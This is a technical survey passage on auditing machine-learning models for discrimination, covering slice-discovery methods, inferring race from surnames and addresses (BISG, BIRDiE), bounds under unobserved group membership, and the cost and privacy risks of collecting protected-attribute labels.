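| | Base rate | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1, group A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Lender 1, group B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
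| Lender 2, group A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Lender 2, group B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Lender 1 satisfies equalised odds exactly. It is less accurate for group B only because more of that group would default, and the lender misjudges defaulters more often than repayers. If the auditor counts each error as a loss of 1 and has 1,000 people in each group, the accuracy gap has a t-statistic of about 6.8 and an effect size of 0.30. Slice Finder would report group B at any effect-size threshold up to 0.30, and the auditor might mistake this for a violation of equalised odds.

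Lender 2 violates equalised odds by 20 percentage points on both rates. It refuses 30% of the creditworthy people in group B and 10% of those in group A. But its error rate for defaulters is 20 points higher in group A, which cancels the difference in overall accuracy, so a search on accuracy finds nothing. Log loss has the same weakness, because a group's average loss also mixes people who would repay with people who would default.

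An auditor can fix the search by running it twice, once on people who would repay (Y = 1) and once on people who would default (Y = 0). Every error among repayers is a wrongful refusal, so their error rate is 1 − TPR, while every error among defaulters is a wrongful approval, so theirs is the false positive rate. For Lender 1, the two groups have equal error rates in both searches (10% among repayers and 30% among defaulters), so the false alarm disappears. For Lender 2, the error rate among repayers is 30% in group B and 10% in group A. The gap among defaulters is the same size, but group A has the higher rate.

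This requires no new software, since Slice Finder accepts any metric that gives each person a score. The auditor should count errors instead of using log loss, which can differ between groups because the model is less confident about one of them, even when its decisions are equally good for both. The repair reduces statistical power. If only 5% of borrowers default, the second search has only 5% of the data.

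### Grouping similar people

Slice Finder can describe a group only by a few exact conditions, while hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) groups people who are similar across many features. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya devised HBAC in 2021 for recommendation systems. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues added statistical tests and applied the method to an algorithm that the Dutch government had used to check student grants.

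The auditor first chooses a bias metric, a number for each person that is higher when the result is worse, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. HBAC starts with everyone in one cluster. In each round, it picks the cluster with the highest standard deviation in the metric, among those it hasn't already picked, and tries to split it in two.

For numeric features, HBAC splits a cluster using k-means, which assigns each person to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. For categories such as type of education, it uses k-modes, in which the centre is the most common value of each feature and distance is the number of features that differ. HBAC keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average metric no lower than the original cluster's. The second condition always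 holds, because the original average lies between the two new averages, so only the minimum size can rule out a split. The auditor sets the maximum number of rounds.

HBAC uses errors to choose which cluster to split, then splits it using only the features. For a metric that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), where e is the cluster's error rate. A cluster with 10% errors has a standard deviation of 0.30 and one with 30% errors has 0.46, so HBAC splits the second one first. k-means or k-modes then divides the people in that cluster along the main differences in their features. If those differences are unrelated to the errors, both new clusters will have about the same error rate.

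The result is a set of non-overlapping clusters with no ready-made descriptions. The auditor has to work out who is in each cluster by comparing its members with everyone else. A cluster might have higher shares of young students and vocational students than average without consisting entirely of either.

Holstege and colleagues showed that the original method could find bias where none existed. They simulated 1,000 people in five groups with no difference in the bias metric between them. Substantial differences appeared when they measured the clusters on the same data HBAC had used to form them, but disappeared on held-out data. Their version therefore forms the clusters on one part of the data, assigns the people in the other part to the nearest cluster centre, and tests each cluster there against everyone outside it. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence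 from each test as the number of clusters grows. In the simulations, this kept false alarms at or below the intended 5% but missed some real differences.

An auditor checking for demographic parity must also choose between two tests. The metric is the model's prediction, and Holstege and colleagues found that predictions often differ significantly between clusters even when the true outcomes are unrelated to the features. They offer a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes many times to see how large a difference arises this way. The ordinary test suits an auditor who objects to any gap in predictions, whatever its origin.

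### Images and the search for similarity

Photographs have no columns to search, so researchers use a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They can then look for groups of images with similar embeddings where the audited model makes many mistakes.

*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) clusters images by their embeddings from the model under audit. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It then keeps the clusters from the stage at which images are most like others in their own cluster and least like those in the nearest other cluster. It shows the developer only the clusters on which the model's accuracy is below two thirds of its overall accuracy, worst first, with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced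 each decision.

Krishnakumar and colleagues ran UDIS on a classifier that was 92% accurate at detecting whether celebrities were smiling. In one low-accuracy cluster, the classifier relied on an artefact above the person's head, and in another on the area around the collarbone. When they trained a classifier to associate black hair with smiling, the heatmaps for the worst clusters centred on the hair. A third model, which listed the objects in photographs, reported cups wherever there was a screen and beds wherever there was a teddy bear.

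All of this evidence consists of examples, and Krishnakumar and colleagues did not measure how often UDIS finds a known problem. They also say that a cluster it finds may not correspond to any protected attribute. The two-thirds cutoff is also a problem for fairness. In the Gender Shades audit, Microsoft's software classified 93.7% of all faces correctly, but only 79.2% of those of darker-skinned women. The cutoff would have been about 62%, so UDIS would have discarded a cluster made up of exactly those women. It would have done the same for the other two products in that audit, although it might have kept a smaller cluster within the group if accuracy there was lower.

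*Domino* (2022) supplied the measurements that UDIS lacked. It used 1,235 test cases built from celebrity photographs, everyday images, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, each with a known slice on which a model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, and others had many wrong outcome labels. In the remaining cases, the model had learned a misleading correlation. For example, a model might detect collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, and so miss patients who have no drain.

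The Domino method has three steps. First it computes embeddings with a network trained on pairs of images and texts, so that a picture of a bird and the word "bird" end up close together. Next it fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example came from one of several hidden slices and estimates what each slice looks like. An example with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ fits slice j in proportion to

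P(slice j) × P(z | slice j) × [P(y | slice j) × P(ŷ | slice j)]^γ

A low γ produces slices of images that look alike, while a high γ produces slices whose images share a type of error. Domino can therefore separate false negatives from false positives, which a search on plain accuracy would merge. In the last step, Domino subtracts the average embedding of a slice's most common class from the slice's own average embedding, then finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

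Domino found the known slice in 36% of cases. This was a clear advance, 12 percentage points above earlier methods, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the known slices. On everyday and celebrity images, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. For misleading correlations in those images, a much simpler baseline that sorted examples by true label and prediction did better. Sorting works here because a model that relies on chest drains, for example, will produce false negatives mostly among patients without them, so those patients end up in the same group. The *Domino* paper warns that tools of this kind could give developers a false sense of security, and that embeddings trained on web data may carry social biases that make some groups harder to find.

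The usual score in these tests is precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. A method can score perfectly and still miss most of the affected group, so *CB-SLICE* (2026) also reports how much of the known slice the discovered one contains. This matters as much as precision in a fairness audit, because an error rate measured on ten people is a poor estimate of the rate for their whole group.

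### Searching with language and medical records

Newer methods use text to find slices as well as to name them. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) looks for what appears in the images a model gets right but is missing from those it gets wrong. It takes one class at a time, such as patients with a collapsed lung, and subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences from captions or radiology reports that are closest to this difference. For collapsed lungs, many of these sentences mentioned chest tubes.

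The language model GPT-4o uses the sentences to generate hypotheses, such as that the classifier depends on chest tubes, and writes new sentences describing each suspected feature. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to those new sentences, gathers the images that seem to lack the feature, and checks whether their error rate is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class. Because LADDER compares people who share the same true outcome, differences in base rates cannot distort its results the way they distort a search on overall accuracy.

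Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with Domino and a later method called Facts on six data sets. LADDER had the highest precision at 10, with an improvement of about 50% on medical images. The three sets of everyday images included Waterbirds, in which the background predicts the type of bird, and the celebrity photographs. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises benchmarks of this sort for testing mostly simplified correlations in whole-image classification. LADDER also depends on what people have written down. If radiology reports never mention a patient's race or disability, the retrieved sentences will not either, and the language model would have to guess. Ghosh and colleagues partly address this by giving the model other records, from which it identified age, the angle of the X-ray and breast implants as sources of error.

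*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) combines such records from the start. It computes separate embeddings for a chest X-ray, the written report and the technical metadata, joins them, and runs Domino's mixture model on the result. To explain each slice, it lists the words more typical of that slice's reports and metadata than of those for correctly classified patients with the same diagnosis.

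They tested the method on classifiers with three planted faults. The first had learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. The second had seen very few side-view images of enlarged hearts. For the third, they had flipped 30% of the labels on frontal images that showed a finding. These are average precisions at 10 over 100 runs for some of the combinations they tried:

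| Information used | Misleading correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No search (all errors together) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The best result, 0.91, came from metadata alone on the rare slice. That slice was defined by the angle of the X-ray, which the metadata records, so the method found a group that was already labelled in the file. As with Slice Finder, a search works best when the relevant attribute is on record but nobody has thought to check it. More information did not always help. With wrong labels, combining image, report and metadata did worse than no search, and with metadata alone more than half of the runs produced no usable slice. Liu and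 colleagues attribute this partly to small test sets of 300 images, of which only 60 belonged to the affected group. Results improved when they raised that share from 20% to 30%.

The figures also make the method look better than it would to an auditor, because each run could produce up to five slices and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted fault. An auditor who doesn't know the fault would have to look through all of them. The word lists can help, but interpreting them takes expertise. In the test with wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable", and an auditor would have to know that portable X-ray machines usually take frontal images to see the connection to those images.

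Another way to tell real patterns from accidental ones is to ask a person about a few examples. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* for errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one demographic group. Their algorithm selects the errors whose membership in the slice is least certain, and an annotator judges whether they belong. For several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. When the slice is a demographic group, the annotator's answers are group labels, although for the comments rather than the people who wrote them.

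## The case for inferred or incomplete attribute data

An auditor who has no recorded protected attributes can sometimes pursue the same aim as an attribute-based audit by predicting the attributes from other information, or by using labels for only some people. This approach appeals most to auditors who must look for discrimination but can't get full labels. American lenders, for example, must show that they don't discriminate by race when they issue credit cards and car loans. But lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except on a voluntary basis to check compliance, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

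### Inferring race from surnames and addresses

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two kinds of census figures, the racial make-up of each area and the frequency of each surname within each racial group. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(r | g) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

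Suppose an area is 30% Black and 70% white, and a certain surname belongs to 0.8% of Black people and 0.2% of white people. Multiplying each group's share of the area by its surname rate gives 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024 for Black residents and 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0014 for white residents. A resident with that surname therefore has a 0.0024 / 0.0038 = 63% chance of being Black, compared with 30% from the address alone.

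The BISG formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) explains. This assumption fails if, for instance, Vietnamese and Indian families live in different parts of a city but the census counts both as Asian. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (Wang and Singh, 2025) notes that BISG also does badly on people who took a new surname when they married someone of another race.

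Regulators and companies still use BISG. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in a discrimination case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because researchers had tested BISG on data where race was known and found that it overstated the gaps between groups. LinkedIn uses BISG to measure fairness across six racial and ethnic categories, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026).

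### Why guessing each person's group distorts the gap

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to assign each person to a group when their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, such as 50%, and treat the guess as a real label. Chen and colleagues showed that the mistakes don't cancel out, because people assigned to the wrong group tend to have a different chance of getting a loan than others in their actual group.

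Their two examples can be described as the policies of two imaginary banks that serve the same two neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants, and the auditor knows only where applicants live.

| Neighbourhood | Applicants | North Bank approves | South Bank approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 in group A, 30 in group B | everyone | 70% of A, 80% of B |
| Low-income | 30 in group A, 70 in group B | nobody | 20% of A, 30% of B |

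North Bank approves 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. But the auditor assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the low-income one to group B, and measures a gap of 100 points. The bank approved everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one, so the auditor counts the 30 successful applicants from group B as group A and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A as group B.

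South Bank favours group B within each neighbourhood, but group A still does better overall, by 55% to 45%. The auditor measures 73% against 27%, a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead. Each applicant counts towards both groups in proportion to the probabilities, so a successful applicant from the high-income neighbourhood adds 0.7 of an approval to group A and 0.3 to group B. For North Bank, this gives a gap of exactly 40 points. For South Bank, it gives 59.2% against 40.8%, a gap of 18 points, which is closer but still too high.

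Weighting goes wrong only when the lender treats the groups differently among people whom the proxy cannot tell apart. With enough data, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and approval, among people with the same proxy values) / (the group's share of applicants)

In both of South Bank's neighbourhoods, the covariance between belonging to group A and getting a loan is −0.021. Group A makes up half the applicants, so weighting overstates its rate by 0.021 / 0.5 = 4.2 points and understates group B's by the same amount. If a lender favoured group A within each neighbourhood instead, weighting would understate the gap.

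Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. The public files omit surnames, so they inferred race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Thresholds overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Higher thresholds produced larger errors and left more applicants unclassified, including 63% of them at a 90% threshold. Weighting understated the gap, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

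The truth lay between the two estimates here, but it doesn't always. For South Bank, both estimates of the gap are too high. In the mortgage data, threshold-based estimates for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants could be too high or too low. Chen and colleagues also warn that the error was smaller at low thresholds because two opposing biases happened to offset each other, which an auditor can't count on elsewhere.

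The size of the error can matter in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis of small-business loan applications through the online marketplace Lendio. The estimated gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when weighted by BISG probabilities and 2.3 points when using race probabilities based on images.

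### Assumptions that give a single answer

An auditor can get an unbiased estimate if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same proxy values. Chen and colleagues point out that this is always true when a model makes the decisions and the proxy includes every input the model uses, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions, whatever their race. The auditor needs a second data set that contains race and all of those inputs, which is much more than a census table of surnames provides.

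Even this is enough only for demographic parity. Equalised odds also depends on who would repay, and applicants of different races may repay at different rates even when their inputs are identical.

A newer method, BIRDiE, replaces the assumption with a different one. *ℓBISG* (2026) gives the condition: among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome must be unrelated to surname. Surnames can then reveal the gap within a neighbourhood. Suppose half the applicants in one area have a surname whose holders are 80% group B, and the other half have one whose holders are 20% group B. The lender approves 56% of the first half and 74% of the second. If a and b are the two groups' approval rates, then

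0.2a + 0.8b = 0.56
0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74

so a = 80% and b = 50%. The gap is 30 points, where weighting would have given only 11. (BIRDiE itself uses a statistical model covering many names and places, but this is the idea behind it.)

For a lender that never looks at names, BIRDiE's assumption is often more plausible than the one behind weighting. BIRDiE's assumption can still fail, because a surname may indicate nationality or class within a racial category, and these can affect income and credit history. An auditor can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because the file doesn't record anyone's race.

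### A range instead of a value

An auditor who makes neither assumption can usually give only a range. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two separate files, one with decisions and proxies but no race, and the other with race and proxies but no decisions. They prove that if the proxies leave both the decision and the group uncertain for some share of people, more than one value for the gap between groups fits both files exactly. Even an infinite amount of the same kind of data would not settle which value is correct. The same is true of gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

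South Bank's high-income neighbourhood shows why. The auditor knows that 70% of its applicants belong to group A and that the bank approves 73% of them, but not how the two overlap. At most, all 70% could be both in group A and approved. At least 43% must be, since 70% and 73% add up to 143%. In general, for a group share p and an approval rate q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share who are in the group and approved ≤ min(p, q)

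In the low-income neighbourhood, where p is 30% and q is 27%, the overlap is between 0% and 27%. Across both neighbourhoods, South Bank may have approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 applicants in group A. It approved 100 people in all, so between 3 and 57 of them were from group B. The gap could therefore range from 14 points in group B's favour to 94 points in group A's. The estimates of 46 and 18 points and the true value of 10 all lie in this range, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

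Better proxies narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were 95% group A and 5% group A, with the same overall approval rates, the gap would have to be between 36 and 56 points. The range would still be 20 points wide, but the auditor could be certain that group A was more likely to get a loan. A proxy that predicts the decision perfectly is just as good as one that predicts the group perfectly. North Bank approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so the only gap that fits its data is the true one, 40 points.

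Kallus and colleagues tried the method on two real problems. In mortgage lending, with location and income as proxies, the ranges were wide, and adding an assumption that rates change smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. In a study of warfarin (a blood thinner) doses, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the ranges narrow. Kallus and colleagues argue that any single number would be spurious without strong assumptions that are often wrong, even though wide ranges are inconvenient for a regulator who wants one number.

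### A limit on how biased a model can be

Sometimes an auditor needs only a guarantee that a model's bias is below some limit. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) derives such a guarantee from the model's bias on the proxy group, the proxy's error rate and the model's error.

Their model gives each person a probability f between 0 and 1 for an outcome Y that is either 0 or 1. Let g be 1 for members of the true group and 0 for everyone else, and let ĝ be the proxy's guess at g. The violation for the group is

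V(g) = |E[g × (f − Y)]|

where E is the average over the whole population. It measures whether predictions for the group are too high or too low on average, which is a different question from equalised odds. The derivation starts by splitting the average into a part the auditor can measure and a part that depends on the proxy's mistakes:

E[g(f − Y)] = E[ĝ(f − Y)] + E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)]

The size of the first part is V(ĝ), the violation for the proxy group. In the second part, g − ĝ is zero for everyone whom the proxy classifies correctly, and only the misclassified people contribute. Their share of the population is the proxy's error rate, err. A prediction can't be wrong by more than 1, so the second part can't exceed err. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives another limit, √(MSE × err), where MSE is the model's mean squared error, the average of (f − Y)². The auditor can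 use whichever is smaller:

V(g) ≤ V(ĝ) + min(err, √(MSE × err))

Suppose the proxy's error rate is 0.05, the model's MSE is 0.10 and the violation for the proxy group is 0.02. The square root of the error rate times the MSE is about 0.071, so the smaller limit is the error rate itself, 0.05, and the true violation is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

The 0.07 limit is less reassuring than it sounds because V averages over the whole population, and people outside the group count as zero. To get the average bias within the group, the auditor has to divide V by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up half the population, the limit becomes 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14. For one that makes up 10%, it is 0.70, which would allow the model to predict an 80% risk for people whose real risk is 10%. For any group smaller than 7%, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out, because the average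 bias can never exceed 1.

A proxy's error rate can be misleading for the same reason. In one of the census experiments, the proxy for Black women had an error rate of only 0.027. But if a group makes up 2.7% of the population, a proxy that never assigned anyone to it would have the same error rate.

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for a stricter measure, which checks for bias separately among people with the same predicted probability. They tested it on a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, with race hidden. Recalibrating the model on the proxy groups lowered the limit from about 0.21 to 0.13. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where they had to infer race and sex from the images, recalibration lowered the limit from 0.42 to 0.13. These are improvements for large groups, but a limit of 0.13 does not constrain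 bias against a group that makes up less than 13% of the population.

### Inferred race in an audit of adverts

Outside researchers who audit social media companies have even less data, because the companies give advertisers only totals. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when these auditors use inferred race. In the audits they consider, the auditor selects an audience that is half Black and half white and runs two adverts aimed at all of it at the same time, such as one for a job and a neutral comparison. Anything that affects both adverts equally, such as who is online, cancels out. If the job advert reaches a smaller share of Black users than the comparison, the company's delivery algorithm is responsible.

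Some American states publish voter files that record race, and earlier auditors used these to build their audiences. In other states, auditors would have to infer race. Imana and colleagues measured the error in such inferences by applying BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, where race is on file. With a 50% threshold, 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black.

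Errors of this size hide much of the bias. Suppose the neutral advert reaches 10% of everyone, while the job advert reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users. With true labels, Black users make up 43.5% of the job advert's audience and 50% of the neutral one's, a difference of 6.5 points. With the inferred labels, half of the users labelled Black see the job advert at the white rate, if people of other races are counted as white, as in the paper's equations. The apparent Black share of the job advert's audience is then 47.8%, and the difference shrinks to 2.2 points.

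Imana and colleagues prove that, under their model, inferred labels always understate a real bias and never create one where none exists. In their simulations with an audience of 10,000, audits using inferred race missed biases that true labels would have detected. In these cases, the advert reached Black users between about 8% and 26% less often than it should have, and white users correspondingly more often.

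They also propose a correction. In the example, the job advert reaches 10.0% of the people labelled Black and 10.9% of those labelled white. The auditor knows the mix of true races in each group from the voter file, and so can calculate the true rates from these two figures, 8.7% for Black users and 11.3% for white users. The auditor then re-estimates how many Black and white users saw each advert and repeats the significance test. With this correction, the test detected the biases it had missed when it relied on inferred race alone.

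The result is promising, but the adverts were simulated and the correction used error rates from the same population. The correction also accounts only for the average effect of inference errors. Scaling up the measured difference to correct for these errors also scales up chance variation, so an ordinary significance test may then produce more false alarms. Meta has a practical stake in the problem. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built a system to reduce bias in the delivery of adverts for housing, jobs and credit, which uses BISG with the same 50% threshold.

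### Labels for only some people

An auditor who has true labels for some people avoids these inference errors but has to check whose labels are missing. The lender in the first example approved 90% of the people who would repay in group A and 70% in group B, a gap of 20 points. Suppose it asks applicants afterwards to state their group, and 90% of approved applicants answer but only 45% of refused ones do. Among those who answer, the approval rates for people who would repay are 95% and 82%, so the measured gap is 12 points. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this underestimate.

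Inference can fill in missing labels, with mixed results. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) tested a version of BISG that adds first names on health records in which some patients' race was entered late. The inferred labels improved estimates of how common each diagnosis, test or procedure was within racial groups. But they significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three outcomes: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and a blood-sugar test.

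Incomplete labels may do less damage when developers use them to correct a model. Wang and Singh used inferred race or gender in six methods of reducing bias. When the inference was reasonably accurate, the models were fairer than the best uncorrected model and about as accurate.

Tomar studied how missing labels affect which fairness method an audit recommends. The study used American census data from 2018 to 2022 and four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, a simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four ways of making it fairer and recommended one. Tomar then repeated the audit with only 0% to 80% of the race and sex labels available. Some versions removed labels at random, and others removed them mostly for people outside the largest group.

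Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons with the full-label audit. Repeating the full-label audit with only a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. Each rerun also drew a different sample of people, so the second figure reflects more than randomness in the algorithms.

With no labels, the rate rose to 60.2%, above the rate for reruns, mostly because of how the audit handled ties. Two of the correction methods do nothing without labels, so they produced the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit chose between them alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

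Tomar hid labels only from training and from the methods that correct the model, and always used every label to measure the gaps and choose a method. These results therefore do not show that an auditor can measure fairness without labels. A company that has labels for 20% of its customers usually has only those labels during evaluation too, and Tomar did not test that case.

### When a smaller gap leaves everyone worse off

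Tomar also used the full labels to check whether a correction that helped on one attribute did harm elsewhere. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point, it also widened the gap between intersectional subgroups or reduced accuracy for the worst-served one. Tomar calls this hidden intersectional regression. Here too the baseline matters, because two runs of the ordinary model with different seeds met the same definition 55.0% of the time.

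Almost all of the excess came from one method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to achieve equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Its rate was 94.2%, compared with 46.9% for the other methods together, which was below the baseline. Few auditors would have recommended most of those thresholds, because they reduced accuracy too much. Only 1.7% of the cases came within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. In those cases the rate was 61.7%, and the confidence interval included the baseline.

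The thresholds reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served subgroup. Part of this loss arose because the thresholds were set to target balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with each true outcome. Balanced accuracy itself fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served subgroup. The method narrowed the gap between subgroups by 8.7 points but made predictions worse for nearly everyone, an effect called levelling down. An auditor could see the overall loss without attribute labels, but would need them to find out whether the worst-served subgroup had lost more than everyone else.

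## What protected-attribute labels cost

Recorded labels avoid the errors of inference, but somebody has to collect them. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations whose work involved algorithmic fairness or the rules on demographic data. Almost all of them called access to such data a significant barrier. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had gender and age. Race was rarely available outside hiring, healthcare and some parts of finance, so most of the interviewees did not test for racial bias at all. A product manager who worked in social media said that whenever the team did an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?" (Many participants came from the interviewers' own networks and 80% worked in the United States, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.)

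### Collection and annotation

An auditor can get labels by asking people for them or by having annotators assign them. Some interviewees said their companies had decided against gathering more detailed or representative data because it cost too much and took too long. Several had to justify the expense by promising better business results, such as growth or revenue. Fairness work often has no visible effect on those measures, and the company could drop the project if the argument failed.

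Asking even one question about a protected attribute is expensive for a company with millions of existing users. A consultant gave the example of a platform that wants to test for gender bias but has never recorded gender. It would have to show all its users a pop-up asking for their gender, and the damage to its reputation could exceed the cost of building the pop-up.

Annotation avoids asking people about their protected attributes, but it takes a lot of labour. The three annotators in the Gender Shades audit made 7,620 judgements to label 1,270 portraits by sex and skin type. A third attribute would have added 3,810. Annotators can judge only what a photograph shows, which excludes religion, sexual orientation and many disabilities.

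Xiang and colleagues instead asked the people in their photographs, and got consent and self-reported attributes from 1,981 people. But in a random sample of that size, a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute only about 20 people.

### How many people an auditor has to label

If a group makes up 1% of the population and its members can't be identified in advance, an auditor who wants 200 of them has to label about 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 people drawn at random. The auditor therefore pays for about 100 labels for each group member found.

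The result is still imprecise. If the model is wrong about 20% of those 200 people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The group's true error rate could be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%. If the model is wrong about 15% of everyone else, the auditor can't rule out that the two rates are equal.

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The table shows how many an auditor has to label, at an error rate of 20%, for groups of different sizes:

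| Group's share of the population | For a margin of 5.5 points | For a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 15,400 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 154,000 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 1.5 million |

An audit for equalised odds needs more labelled people, because it measures errors separately for each true outcome. If half of the 200 would repay a loan, the auditor can estimate the true positive rate from only 100 people, and the margin of error grows to 7.8 points.

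Targeted sampling can reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and half of its members live in districts that hold 5% of the population. The group makes up 10% of those districts, so the auditor can find 200 members by labelling 2,000 residents. Elsewhere, only about one person in 190 belongs to the group, so finding 200 members would take 38,000 labels. But an auditor who samples only those districts learns nothing about members who live elsewhere, whose incomes and credit histories may be different.

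Recruiting volunteers is cheaper still. The British police test had only 401 people, 60 of them Black women. Volunteers suit a test of face recognition because the auditor can stage the photographs and knows the right answers. They are little use for auditing a loan model because nobody knows whether they would have repaid a loan they never took out.

### Labels that are wrong or missing

A low rate of labelling error can distort the figures for a small group. In the earlier example of 20,000 people, 200 belong to the group. If 1% of the other 19,800 are wrongly labelled as members, that adds 198 people, and about half of those labelled as members are not in the group. If the model is wrong about 20% of true members and 10% of everyone else, the auditor will measure error rates of about 15% for the group and 10% for everyone else, a gap of 5 points instead of 10.

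Using several annotators reduces such errors, but perhaps not enough. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. For the 1% group, majority voting still produces 554 false members and 194 true ones, so the 10-point gap appears as 2.6 points. In practice the majority is probably less reliable, because annotators tend to mislabel the same ambiguous photographs.

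Merging categories, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin types, limits the effect of labeling errors but loses detail. Their audit could not show whether error rates were higher for the darkest skin type than for the other two in its group.

Self-reported labels have different problems. The social media product manager told Andrus and colleagues about a platform with four gender options: male, female, custom and unknown. "Unknown" covered both people who had declined to answer and people who had never answered, and a user could choose "custom" without being non-binary. An error rate for "custom" or "unknown" users would be hard to interpret.

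A person's own answer is sometimes the wrong label for an audit. One consultant had worked on a system where users were suspected of treating each other differently based on perceived race. An annotator's guess may measure perceived race better than self-identification does, but a company that guessed its users' race could expect a backlash.

Many people don't answer when asked for their protected attributes. An interviewee from American finance described the response to optional surveys as incredibly low, and the company used the answers only to check labels it had inferred. If one person in ten responds, an auditor who needs 20,000 labels has to ask 200,000 people. A larger survey also doesn't remove the bias that arises when rejected applicants answer less often than approved ones.

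When a mortgage applicant in the United States declines to give their race, ethnicity or sex, the lender must note it as far as possible from the person's appearance or surname, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. The resulting file is more complete but mixes what applicants say about themselves with what loan officers assumed. Lenders can also choose between broad and detailed racial categories for each application, so a file may separate Vietnamese from Indian applicants in some rows and list them all as Asian in others.

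### Privacy and liability

Someone who obtains a record of a person's religion, disability or sexual orientation can use it to harass or exclude that person. The harm may last, because people cannot replace these attributes the way they can replace a stolen password. The danger is greatest for the people the audit is meant to protect, but random sampling also exposes many others. To find 200 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the auditor has to hold sensitive records on about 19,800 people outside it.

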